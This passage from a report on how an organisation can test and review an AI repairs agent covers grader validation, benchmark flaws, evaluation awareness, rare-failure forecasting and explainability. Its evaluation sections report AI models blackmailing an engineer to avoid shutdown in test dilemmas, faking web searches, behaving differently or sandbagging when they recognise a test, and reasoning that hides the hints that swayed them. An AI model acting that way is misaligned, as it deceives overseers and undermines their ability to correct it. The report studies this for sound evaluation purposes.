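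Robustness is an agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, so an agent whose accuracy falls from 90% to 81% scores 0.9. Most of the 15 models that Rabanser and colleagues tested lost little accuracy when tools broke or formats changed, but many lost more when the instructions were only rephrased. That is a concern for a service that receives 10,000 differently worded messages a month.

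Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, for example if it is right on 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence. But an agent that states 95% confidence on every request, and is right on 95% of them, is perfectly calibrated and still doesn't help the clerk choose which requests to check. The clerk also needs the agent to discriminate, by stating higher confidence on the requests it gets right than on those it gets wrong. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on a set of customer-service tasks but not on a set of general research tasks.

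The safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity of violations. Rabanser and colleagues leave it out of their overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would score 0.99. They found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, up to mid-2026, while accuracy had risen much faster. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The study used only two benchmarks, with one set-up for each, so the office should not use its rankings to choose a model, but the results give good reason to doubt that a more capable model will also be more reliable.

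### Checking the grader

Staff cannot read 3,000 replies every time the supplier changes something, so the office will probably use a model to grade most of them. El Filali and Bedar (2026) point out in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that the results then inherit that model's biases and failures. They also warn that ready-made measures such as "helpfulness" often record whether an answer seems helpful, not whether it is true. A warm reply promising a plumber on Tuesday would score well even if nobody had booked one.

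The usual check is to compare the grader with human markers. The office should separately measure the share of bad replies that the grader catches and the share of good replies that it wrongly flags. Overall agreement is misleading when failures are rare. If 3% of replies contain a false promise, a grader that passes every reply agrees with the human markers 97% of the time.

Suppose staff find that the grader catches 80% of false promises and wrongly flags 1% of good replies. If it flags 4% of all replies, the true failure rate is (0.04 − 0.01) ÷ (0.80 − 0.01), or about 3.8%. If it flags none out of 300, the highest plausible rate is 3 ÷ (300 × 0.8), or 1.25%, compared with 1% for a grader that catches every false promise.

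Staff need many known failures to measure what share of failures the grader catches, but a good agent produces few. They could plant false promises in 100 replies, but planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones. With only 100 examples, an estimate of 80% could also easily be eight percentage points too high or too low. El Filali and Bedar regard reading the records by hand and sorting the failures into types as the most important part of evaluation. This would also help the office discover kinds of failure that its grader's instructions don't cover.

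### Benchmarks and local tests

A supplier may offer benchmark scores in place of all this work, but these scores can be too low or too high. One of the benchmarks Rabanser and colleagues used simulates customer service, with bookings and refunds much like those a repairs agent would handle. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Agents' accuracy was significantly higher on the remaining 26. Scores can be too high when models have seen test material in training or when tests are too weak to reject bad solutions, and Albayaydh and colleagues review evidence of both.

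Even a sound benchmark tests a model on cases from outside the organisation. Badagi and colleagues suggest using benchmarks to choose a model and tests on the organisation's own data to decide whether it is ready, which seems sensible.

Epic, a medical records software company, supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on their own hospital's patients. The model missed about two-thirds of those with sepsis, although it raised alerts during 18% of all hospital stays.

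Outside tests of the first version of Epic's sepsis model gave very different results. Researchers often score such models by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the AUCs in these tests ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. A hospital that relied on another hospital's result could have bought a model that gave useful warnings or one that did slightly worse than chance.

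The first version of Epic's sepsis model used the same fixed formula everywhere. In November 2022, Epic released a second version, which trains on each hospital's own data, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* followed 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found better scores, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92. Results still varied widely between institutions, and most hospitals would have had many false alarms. The study recommends that each hospital test the model locally.

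A model with a good AUC can still raise many false alarms when the condition it detects is rare. If the repairs agent caught 90 of the month's 100 emergencies but wrongly marked 5% of the other 9,900 requests as urgent, it would produce 585 urgent jobs. Only 15% of those would be real emergencies, so the night plumber would soon stop hurrying to urgent jobs.

Local testers also have to decide what counts as a single case. Many of the sepsis studies evaluated each patient once, by the highest risk score during the stay, which can give credit for a warning that came too late to help. Similarly, an agent that recognises a gas leak only on the tenant's third message would pass a test that scored each tenant once, but fail one that scored each message.

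### Making tests resemble real use

The most direct way to make tests realistic is to use real requests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes recent conversations between users and an existing model, removes the last reply, and has the new model write its own. Fixed graders count each kind of misbehaviour in the new replies to forecast how often it will occur after release. The same graders then count it in real use, which shows how good the forecast was. OpenAI has started using the method alongside its other pre-release checks, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

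For behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. It was less accurate at forecasting actual rates. For GPT-5.4, only 11 of its 20 category forecasts were closer to the real rate than an assumption of no change. The worst forecast was for a behaviour in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many.

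Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments rather than from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The housing office should therefore build its test copy of the booking system as carefully as it chooses its test messages. If the test copy always responds immediately with up-to-date records, testing will not show what the agent does when the real system times out.

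Williams and colleagues also tried replaying the work of programming agents, whose actions change files and other systems. One model simulated the responses of the agents' tools, and another classified the records as real or simulated. With little help, the simulation passed as real 11.6% of the time. With the original conversation, the right version of the code, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services, it passed 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The office could build something similar from a year of booking logs.

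The forecasts and the later measurements depended on the same graders, so a fault they could not recognise would be missing from both. The method also replaces only one reply in each conversation, so it may not capture how tenants change their behaviour once they are dealing with an agent. For instance, they might send more messages because they get an answer at midnight.

### Tests that leak into training

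A test becomes less informative once developers train the system to pass it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a test of fictional ethical dilemmas, in which earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained a model on examples of good behaviour in them. The best version of this training cut misconduct on the test from 22% to about 3%, and a larger set of examples cut it to about 1%. But this training did not reduce misconduct in a separate set of audits, so the test had mostly stopped being a way to detect the problem.

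Other training did improve behaviour outside the test. In one experiment, the model learned to advise users about their own ethical dilemmas, a task quite unlike the test. It did as well on the test as it had with the earlier training, and better on the audits, using about one twenty-eighth as much data. A low score after training can therefore reflect a wider change in behaviour, but a reviewer needs a different test to find out whether it does.

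If the office sends its supplier 12 messages that the agent mishandled, and the supplier returns a version that handles all 12, the supplier may have fixed the cause or may have just added the 12 examples to the prompt. The office can tell only by testing the new version on messages that are difficult in the same way but that the supplier hasn't seen. It should therefore keep some past messages hidden from both the supplier and its own developers.

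Repeated attempts can weaken a test even without any training. A version that fails on 1% of requests has a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests. If the supplier submits ten such versions, and their failures are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The test report should therefore include the number of versions tested before the one that passed.

### Models that recognise a test

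Models can often tell tests from real use. In OpenAI's study, a model asked to classify records labelled 98.9–100% of runs from standard tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones. It recognised many of the standard tests from exam-style questions and requests for a file with a typical test name. The low figure for replayed conversations is a strong argument for using real messages in tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to make the same distinction across 13 benchmarks. Their AUC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each company's closed models, the newest did best.

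A propensity test can mislead in either direction if the model recognises that it is being tested. The model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it has inferred that the simulation isn't real. In a capability test, it may deliberately underperform or exploit its knowledge of how tests work.

Evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. In *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models that a prompt was a test greatly reduced the measured bias. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more in some scenarios after Anthropic suppressed signs of test awareness. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work on open reasoning models in which adding or removing statements such as "this is a test" had at most small effects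 on their answers. These results may differ because recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, a finding summarised in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), so a reviewer cannot assume that a model with one has the other.

Searching a model's reasoning for remarks about tests is not enough to establish whether it recognises that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open models and found internal signals in all of them that separated test prompts from ordinary ones. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign of awareness. The paper also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

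For the repairs agent, this problem probably affects some hazards more than others. There is little reason to expect the agent to misread fewer addresses when it recognises a test. Its willingness to break a rule, such as by booking an unqualified contractor to meet a target, is more likely to depend on whether the situation looks real. The office can remove obvious clues, such as tenants called "Test User 4", and repeat some tests with a note saying that they are tests. If the note changes the results much, the agent behaves differently when told it is being tested, and good scores deserve less trust. If the results stay the same, being tested may not affect the agent's behaviour, or the agent may have recognised the tests without the note.

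### Agents that belong to somebody else

The office cannot fully test how its agent will deal with agents run by other organisations. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. If one organisation governs all the agents, it can test them together. If several organisations share a set of rules, as the office and its main contractors might, they can agree to a joint trial. In an open environment, the office does not know which agents its own will meet. For example, a tenant's AI assistant might send the repairs agent 40 reminders on the morning of its first day.

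Testers can write stand-ins for these outside agents, which may reveal obvious problems such as endless exchanges of confirmations. But a clean result with stand-ins doesn't show that the system will work with the real agents, which may run on other models, follow instructions the office never sees, and change without notice.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Pass-or-fail tests discard some useful information. Two messages may both pass even though the agent would mishandle one once in 100 runs and the other once in a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this difference to predict failures that have not yet appeared. For each test message, they estimate an elicitation probability, the chance that one run on that message produces the unwanted behaviour. They then examine how the highest elicitation probability grows with the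 number of messages.

The researchers found that the elicitation probability of the worst message often grows in a regular way as the number of messages, n, increases. If p is that probability, −log p tends to shrink by a constant proportion each time n grows tenfold. They fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set and extended it to larger values of n.

Suppose the office tests 1,000 messages. The worst message in every 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the worst in the whole 1,000 has one of 1%. With ten times as many messages, −log p (in natural logarithms) therefore falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with 10,000 messages, it reaches 3.1, a probability of about 4.6%. In a month with that many messages, the office should expect at least one that goes wrong in about one run in 20, even if every test message passed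 on its first run.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst result from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is good for such a long extrapolation, but it still means the office's 4.6% could really be 0.5% or 46%. Across all their misuse settings, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

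The method may also be too expensive for a buyer. In most of the experiments, the researchers could read the probability of a particular output directly from the model. Without that access, the office would have to run each message hundreds or thousands of times, though it could stop early on those that look safe. Forecasts are also reliable only if real messages come from the same mixture as the test messages. A cold winter or a determined attacker would change that mixture.

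Later work has the same weakness in a less obvious form. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts for unseen queries, using 309 harmful requests with 25 paraphrases of each. It split the 7,725 paraphrases at random, so versions of the same request would normally fall on both sides of the split. This shows that the method can make forecasts for new wordings, but is weaker evidence that it can do so for new kinds of request.

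### What a reviewer may conclude from a clean result

Suppose the agent has now handled 3,000 different messages, drawn at random from last year's, and the grader has found no false promises. Staff have checked that the grader catches 90% of false promises. A reviewer could reasonably sign this statement: "With 95% confidence, this version makes false promises in at most about 0.11% of messages like last year's, or 11 a month." The reviewer could not extend it to the supplier's next version, to a newly acquired block with unfamiliar heating, or to an attacker who keeps trying.

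A clean result also covers only the faults that graders checked for. If the office tests each of the 32 hazards on its list with a separate set of 300 messages, faults that occur 1% of the time each have a 5% chance of going undetected. If all 32 were that common, there would be an 81% chance of missing at least one. It is better to grade every run for every hazard that could arise in it. Then 300 runs with no failures put an upper limit of about 1% on the combined failure rate, which is a much stronger result than 300 clean runs graded for a single hazard.

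For some serious failures, no practical number of tests can give enough assurance. To show with 95% confidence that the agent mishandles fewer than one message in a million, the office would need three million tests without a failure, which is 25 years' worth of its messages. A reviewer who needs that level of assurance about gas leaks has to get it from a simpler safeguard that staff can check directly, not from testing the model. One such safeguard is the rule that sends any message mentioning a smell to a person, though even that rule will miss a tenant who describes the danger in other words.

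## Must a system be explainable to pass?

An AI system can pass a review without being explainable if something else serves the purpose of an explanation. For some decisions there is no adequate substitute, and ranking tenants' repair requests is probably one of them. Researchers and lawyers disagree about how common such decisions are, partly because they want explanations for different purposes. An engineer wants to find faults, a tenant wants to know why the plumber hasn't come, and an auditor wants to know who is responsible. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) quotes the drug company AstraZeneca's principle that "decisions are explainable", but a reviewer who applies such a general rule must still decide who needs the explanation and what it should contain.

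### The case for models people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations should make high-stakes decisions with models that people can read directly, such as a short list of if-then rules. She rejects the common belief that such models are less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of arrests. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts this as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information.

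Readable models can even end up more accurate, because they let people see what is wrong with the data. When Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures in New York, the algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed set of data. Interpreting the results and correcting the data improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

People can also combine a readable model with what they know. COMPAS does not factor in how serious the current charge is, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know they need to. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

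Rudin's evidence on accuracy applies less well to the repairs agent, because a list of rules cannot interpret the free text that tenants write. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) leaves a little room for such cases, advising against black boxes in high-stakes decisions "unless absolutely necessary". It also says that most people never try to build a readable alternative. Reviewers can require the owner to build one and report how it compares with the agent.

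### The case for relying on tests

Opponents of a general explainability requirement often point to medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still cannot fully explain why lithium steadies mood. A convincing explanation can also be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer returning, until trials showed the theory was false. On this view, a hospital that chooses a readable model over a more accurate opaque one may harm patients for the sake of an explanation they do not need. Opponents argue that the hospital should instead test the opaque model on the exact task it will perform, compare its results with current practice, and use it only for that task.

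Both sides can claim support from a study of pneumonia by Rich Caruana and colleagues. A neural network predicted deaths more accurately than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Asthmatic patients did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who needed intensive care would have sent asthmatic patients home. The researchers preferred a less accurate model whose weight for asthma they could see and change.

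The repairs service could have a similar problem. Suppose clerks have always rushed to help tenants with home dialysis machines, so those tenants rarely came to harm. A model trained on past harm might learn that dialysis makes a request less urgent. A surveyor reading a points table would notice this rule at once, whereas a tester would find it only if they thought to test messages about dialysis. But the surveyor would recognise the danger only because they know about dialysis, since the table itself would not show it.

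The comparison with medicine has limits. Unlike aspirin, an AI system can change when its supplier releases an update, and the office's worst failures may be too rare for any practical number of tests to measure. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. That case would also apply to an agent that books contractors before anyone checks its work.

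### The case for studying design and records

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) rejects the idea that any system is wholly impossible to understand. People choose a system's purpose, decide what it should do and judge it good enough to use, so a reviewer can ask who set the requirements, what alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. The reviewer can then check the answers against the system's inputs, outputs and effects. Kroll says that an organisation that releases an inadequate system should be accused of malpractice, even if its model is complicated.

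OpenAI's training records revealed the source of the goblin habit, which partly supports Kroll. However, they helped only after the habit had appeared, and a buyer would need a contract that gives it access to such records. Under Kroll's approach, the tenant also may not learn why the agent put her request 400th, since even a well-kept file may explain only why the office chose the agent.

### The duty to give real reasons

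Administrative law often requires public bodies to give reasons for their decisions. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that outsiders need to understand the reasons, evidence and assumptions behind a decision and, separately, who was responsible for it. He proposes that US agencies keep a dossier on each AI system they use, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions, and that courts defer to agencies that have audited their systems properly. This would help a judge decide whether an agency was entitled to rely on a system, but a person who has lost a benefit may still need to know what counted against them.

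The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, dealt with that need in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month. A mobile operator in Austria had turned a customer away because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides what she may see.

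The word "actually" matters because the result Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer may have differed from the one it used. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* explains that the company must account for any discrepancy, since she needs the real basis of the decision to contest it. If she were given a plausible reason that the system did not use, she would argue about the wrong thing. An office in the EU would need legal advice on whether this rule covers its repair rankings. The answer may depend on how much of the decision the clerk really makes.

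Other governments have tried to specify what an explanation must contain. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies warned in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* that Canada's requirement for a "meaningful explanation" was so vague that departments might treat clients differently. They proposed that each explanation cover the system's role, the data it used, the criteria it applied, and its output. French law also requires, where appropriate, an account of how much each criterion counted in the person's case. An office could describe a neural network's role and data, but it could not honestly tell a tenant how much weight the network gave to her broken boiler.

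The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in the version current in April 2024, requires an explanation whenever a system at Level II or above contributes to the denial of a benefit or service. A low ranking delays a repair but doesn't deny it, so a tenant who waited a week too long might never receive an explanation. The office should set a stricter rule and explain any ranking when a tenant asks.

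### Explanations produced after the fact

When a model is not readable, developers can add a method that explains its outputs afterwards. Feature attribution, a common kind, scores how much each part of the input contributed to a result. For example, it might give the word "baby" a high score and "kitchen" a low one. Some methods calculate these scores from the model's internal workings, while others remove words and observe how the output changes.

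Rudin argues that such explanations must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the model would be a readable replacement for it. If a simplified account agrees with the model 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is unreliable, and the clerk does not know which. Even an account that matched every output could give the wrong reasons. Rudin says the news organisation ProPublica got the reasons wrong when it approximated COMPAS with a simpler model that used race and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. COMPAS may instead have used age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data.

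Attributions can also be too vague to help. Rudin shows a picture of a husky with highlighted areas that supposedly explain why a model recognised a dog. The highlighting looks almost the same when the method explains why the picture might show a flute. It shows which parts of the picture the model used, but not how the model used them.

Changing one fact and running the model again gives more dependable information. If adding "the water is near the light" moves a request from 400th to 12th in repeated runs, the office knows this fact matters for that request. It can tell the tenant so without knowing how the model works inside. But many other changes might also have moved the request, and this test would not reveal them.

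### What a model's written reasoning shows

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like the explanation a reviewer wants. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. To test this, they often ask a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer, and check whether a model that switches to that answer mentions the hint.

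In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint towards a wrong answer. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured the answer and that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of 35,856 hinted runs. Another AI model judged that the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%.

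Acknowledgement was most common, at 79.4%, when the hint supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answers. It was 53.9% for the professor's opinion and 35.5% for the supposed earlier answer. Repair requests often contain similar social pressure. A tenant might write "your office called this urgent last time", and the agent could move the request up the queue without mentioning that sentence in its reasoning.

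These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. A second way of judging the same cases gave 82.6% overall. DeepSeek-R1, which Young tested, acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, but only 39% in an earlier study with less explicit hints. Young also asked each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have changed by chance rather than because of the hint. A supplier's claim that its model's reasoning is "90% faithful" means little without the details of the test.

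A rougher keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young interprets this gap as systematic suppression, but a simpler explanation is that the models had to pick one answer and short replies leave things out. Either way, a clerk who sees only the final answer would usually miss what influenced it.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since a short text cannot describe everything that happens inside a network. When they tested three small models, at least 80% of the reasoning failed the usual hint test. Replacing the failed reasoning with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so some of that reasoning had affected the answers even though it left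 out the hint.

They also had the models answer each question 128 times and measured the chance that at least one of k explanations would mention the hint. If n answers follow the hint and c of their explanations mention it, that chance is

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint, one model reached almost 90% at k = 16, while the other two stayed below 50%. For two less conspicuous kinds of hint, extra attempts made little difference. The 90% figure is also less reassuring than it sounds. If only 16 of 128 explanations mention the hint, the formula still gives about 90% for k = 16, but a clerk who reads one explanation has a one-in-eight chance of seeing it.

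An omission does not prove the rest of the reasoning false, as Zaman and Srivastava rightly argue, but a tenant still cannot challenge a factor that the explanation leaves out. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes models trained to reason at length as more faithful than others but "far from perfect". Reviewers can use written reasoning as a source of leads. If the agent writes that it ranked a request low because the tenant complains a lot, they should investigate, but complaints may have affected the ranking even if the agent does not mention them.

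Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, translate the signals in each layer of a network into words as the model writes, then train a classifier to recognise when the model's reasoning becomes unfaithful. The method worked on different datasets and kinds of model, but it needs access to the model's internal signals, which a housing office that uses a supplier's service normally lacks. The office could ask whether its supplier does such work, but should not make a launch depend on it yet.

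### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Even a faithful explanation may not improve a clerk's decisions. In a 2021 study, Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people AI help with tasks such as judging the tone of reviews and answering law school entrance test questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. In another 2021 study, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate flat prices with a model's help. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

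These results weaken the case for relying on an explanation attached to every ranking as a form of oversight. They bear less on Rudin's proposal, because a surveyor who spends two days studying a points table before launch is doing a different job from a clerk with 300 requests to confirm. Kroll suggests checking whether explanations improve how well people and the system perform together on a particular task. The office could plant 20 wrong rankings among 200 past requests, show explanations to half the clerks, and compare how many errors each group catches. If the explanations do not help clerks catch more errors, the office should not require clerks to read them.

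### What could replace an explanation

| Purpose | Possible replacement | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Behavioural tests and incident records | Faults that nobody thought to test for |
| Giving a tenant reasons | A person who reads the request and decides | A person who copies the agent's answer and makes up a reason |
| Correcting a bad decision | A quick appeal to someone with the power to change it | Tenants who do not know there is anything to appeal |
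| Assigning responsibility | Logs, version records and a named owner | Disputes between the supplier and the office over the cause |

A human decision can replace an explanation of the model only if the person actually makes the decision. Canada's directive requires a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, but Bitar and colleagues warn that people's trust in automated outputs may undermine this safeguard. If the clerk confirms a ranking without reading the message, any reason she later gives the tenant is a guess about what the agent did. The tenant needs the real reason even if officials also invent reasons for their decisions, as defenders of opaque systems argue. Their argument is a fair objection to holding software to a higher standard than staff.

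Appeals work best for decisions that people know about and staff can reverse. A tenant who receives a letter refusing a repair can appeal, and a surveyor can reassess the problem without knowing why the agent refused. A tenant with a low ranking gets no letter, and the ceiling may have fallen by the time she complains.

Assigning responsibility depends least on explaining the model. If the agent sends a gas report to the ordinary queue, the log can show which version ran, what it received and what it did, and the signed decision records who accepted the risk. A complete account of the model's weights would not show who approved the launch or who ignored the warning. If the supplier blames the office's instructions, the supplier and the office can replay the logged message with and without those instructions.

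### Which parts of the repairs agent need to be explainable

*A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* argues that a general demand for explicable AI is misguided, and cites a suggestion to use opaque algorithms for decisions that don't need an explanation. The office can consider separately whether each of the agent's tasks needs one. Nobody needs to know why a reply begins with an apology if the reply is polite and correct, so the office can judge drafts by testing them. The ranking determines who waits, and the affected tenants can't see it or easily appeal it, so it should follow a rule that staff can read.

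A language model could still read the messages. It would pick out a few facts, and a points table would turn those facts into a rank:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| No heating or hot water | 3 |
| Water still coming in | 3 |
| Outside door will not lock | 3 |
| Freezing weather | 2 |
| A baby or somebody over 75 in the home | 2 |

Suppose a tenant without heating in January gets five points, three for the heating and two for the weather. If the office sends her this breakdown, she can see that the model missed the fact that she has a baby. Correcting the mistake raises her score to seven. The model remains opaque, but anyone can check the facts it extracted against her message. The office would still have to test whether the model misses more facts in short or badly spelled messages.

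The points table also has to be accurate enough. Suppose the table identifies 90 of the month's 100 emergencies, while a ranking by the language model alone identifies 97. Using only the table would miss seven more emergencies a month, a serious drawback even though the table is easier to understand. The office could let the model flag any request for a person to read at once, but never move a request down the queue. If the model flagged 3% of requests, staff would read about ten extra messages a day. A tenant further down the queue could still learn what her score was based on.

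Both tasks are involved when a tenant asks the agent why she is waiting. A language model can write a convincing answer even without access to the real reason, so the reply should copy the facts and points from the record. Before launch, testers could ask the agent this question about 300 past requests and count every reason missing from the record as a failure.

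## Who should do the reviewing?

The housing office employs surveyors who can tell an urgent leak from a slow one, and IT staff who can secure a server. But nobody there could work out whether 300 clean test results came from 300 different messages or from 30 messages reworded ten times. Reviewing the repairs agent takes that skill and several others, as well as people who can report bad news without suffering for it.

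### The skills a review needs

Somebody who knows the work, such as a surveyor, has to judge the agent's answers, because other reviewers are unlikely to notice when a sensible-sounding reply sends a plasterer to a ceiling that is still wet. An analyst trained in statistics and machine learning has to check whether the test sample resembles real requests, how often the grader is wrong, and how many versions failed before this one passed. A security tester tries to misuse the agent's permissions. A lawyer works out which duties apply, including what the office must tell a tenant who asks for reasons. The review also needs somebody who knows the tenants, especially those who never complain.

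A conventional IT review usually includes security staff and can call on a lawyer or privacy officer. Service staff often help with acceptance testing, but they compare outputs with prepared answers and seldom get to question the test cases. The analyst and the tenants are usually missing, and adding them matters more than adding another manager to a change board that already approves nearly everything.

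The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires federal departments to use at least one expert reviewer for a system at impact Level II or III. A Level IV system needs at least two reviewers, who must produce at least two independent reports. Each reviewer should have five years of relevant work experience, though a department may accept a mix of education and experience instead. The expertise should cover both technical subjects, such as data science, and ethical ones, such as privacy or public policy.

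One person rarely has both the technical skill to review a system and an understanding of the people it affects. A data scientist who spots a badly drawn sample may not ask what happens to a tenant who writes "leak kitchen". The guide strongly recommends including several experts at every level, and people from affected groups where possible. But a department could meet the minimum for a Level III system with a single reviewer, which would be too few for an agent like the housing office's.

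### Independence from the builders

IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for the independent checking of software, divides independence into three kinds. Technical independence means that the reviewers did not help to build the system. Managerial independence means that someone other than the project manager decides what they examine. Financial independence means that the project does not control their budget. A colleague who works alongside the developers might meet none of these conditions, even with the best intentions.

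US banks have long divided responsibility for the models they use to estimate credit losses and other risks. Developers build and test a model. Validators then judge whether it works as expected and what its limits are. Internal auditors check whether the bank's whole procedure is rigorous, generally without repeating the validators' work. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls the aim "effective challenge", which takes expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get things changed.

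Reviewers also need enough standing to get their findings acted on, which organisations can easily forget. Suppose a junior analyst finds that the agent's grader misses one false promise in five, and the project manager thanks her and files the note. She has expertise and independence, but nothing changes. The housing office could fix this by giving its lead reviewer direct access to the chief executive and requiring a written answer to every objection.

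The new guidance replaced the regulators' 2011 version. It is not enforceable, and it excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call novel and rapidly evolving. It covers a bank's neural network for scoring loans but not its customer-service agent, although the bank's ordinary risk management should still guide how it controls the agent. In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, another of the regulators, announced a plan to ask the public "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The separation of roles is still worth copying, because an organisation has more reason for effective challenge with an agent that can act on its own than with a loan-scoring model.

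Bank validators are still employees of the bank. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) classes the validation that the 2011 guidance called for as self-assessment, because it lacked strong safeguards against conflicts of interest. That description is fair, but an internal team can read design records, inspect training data and interview engineers, whereas outside auditors often get only a model's outputs.

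Raji and colleagues designed an internal audit around that access. Their method, SMACTR, takes its name from its five stages and sets out what the people building a system must hand over and what the auditors must do with it:

| Stage | The product team supplies | The auditors do |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Its stated principles and the product requirements | Review the ethics of the proposed use and its likely social impact |
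| Mapping | Past design records and time for interviews | Record who did what, and start the failure analysis |
| Artifact collection | Documents describing the model and its data | Check them against a list and chase what is missing |
| Testing | The system | Try to make it fail, then rank the risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Its share of a joint repair plan | Write the final report |

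An IT department would probably skip the interviews, but they can reveal what the documents leave out. An engineer might mention that the team chose its urgency score because it was easy to calculate, a reason that would never appear in a requirements document. Raji and colleagues also allow auditors to write missing documents themselves. A small organisation should avoid this where it can, since the auditor would then have to judge their own description of the system.

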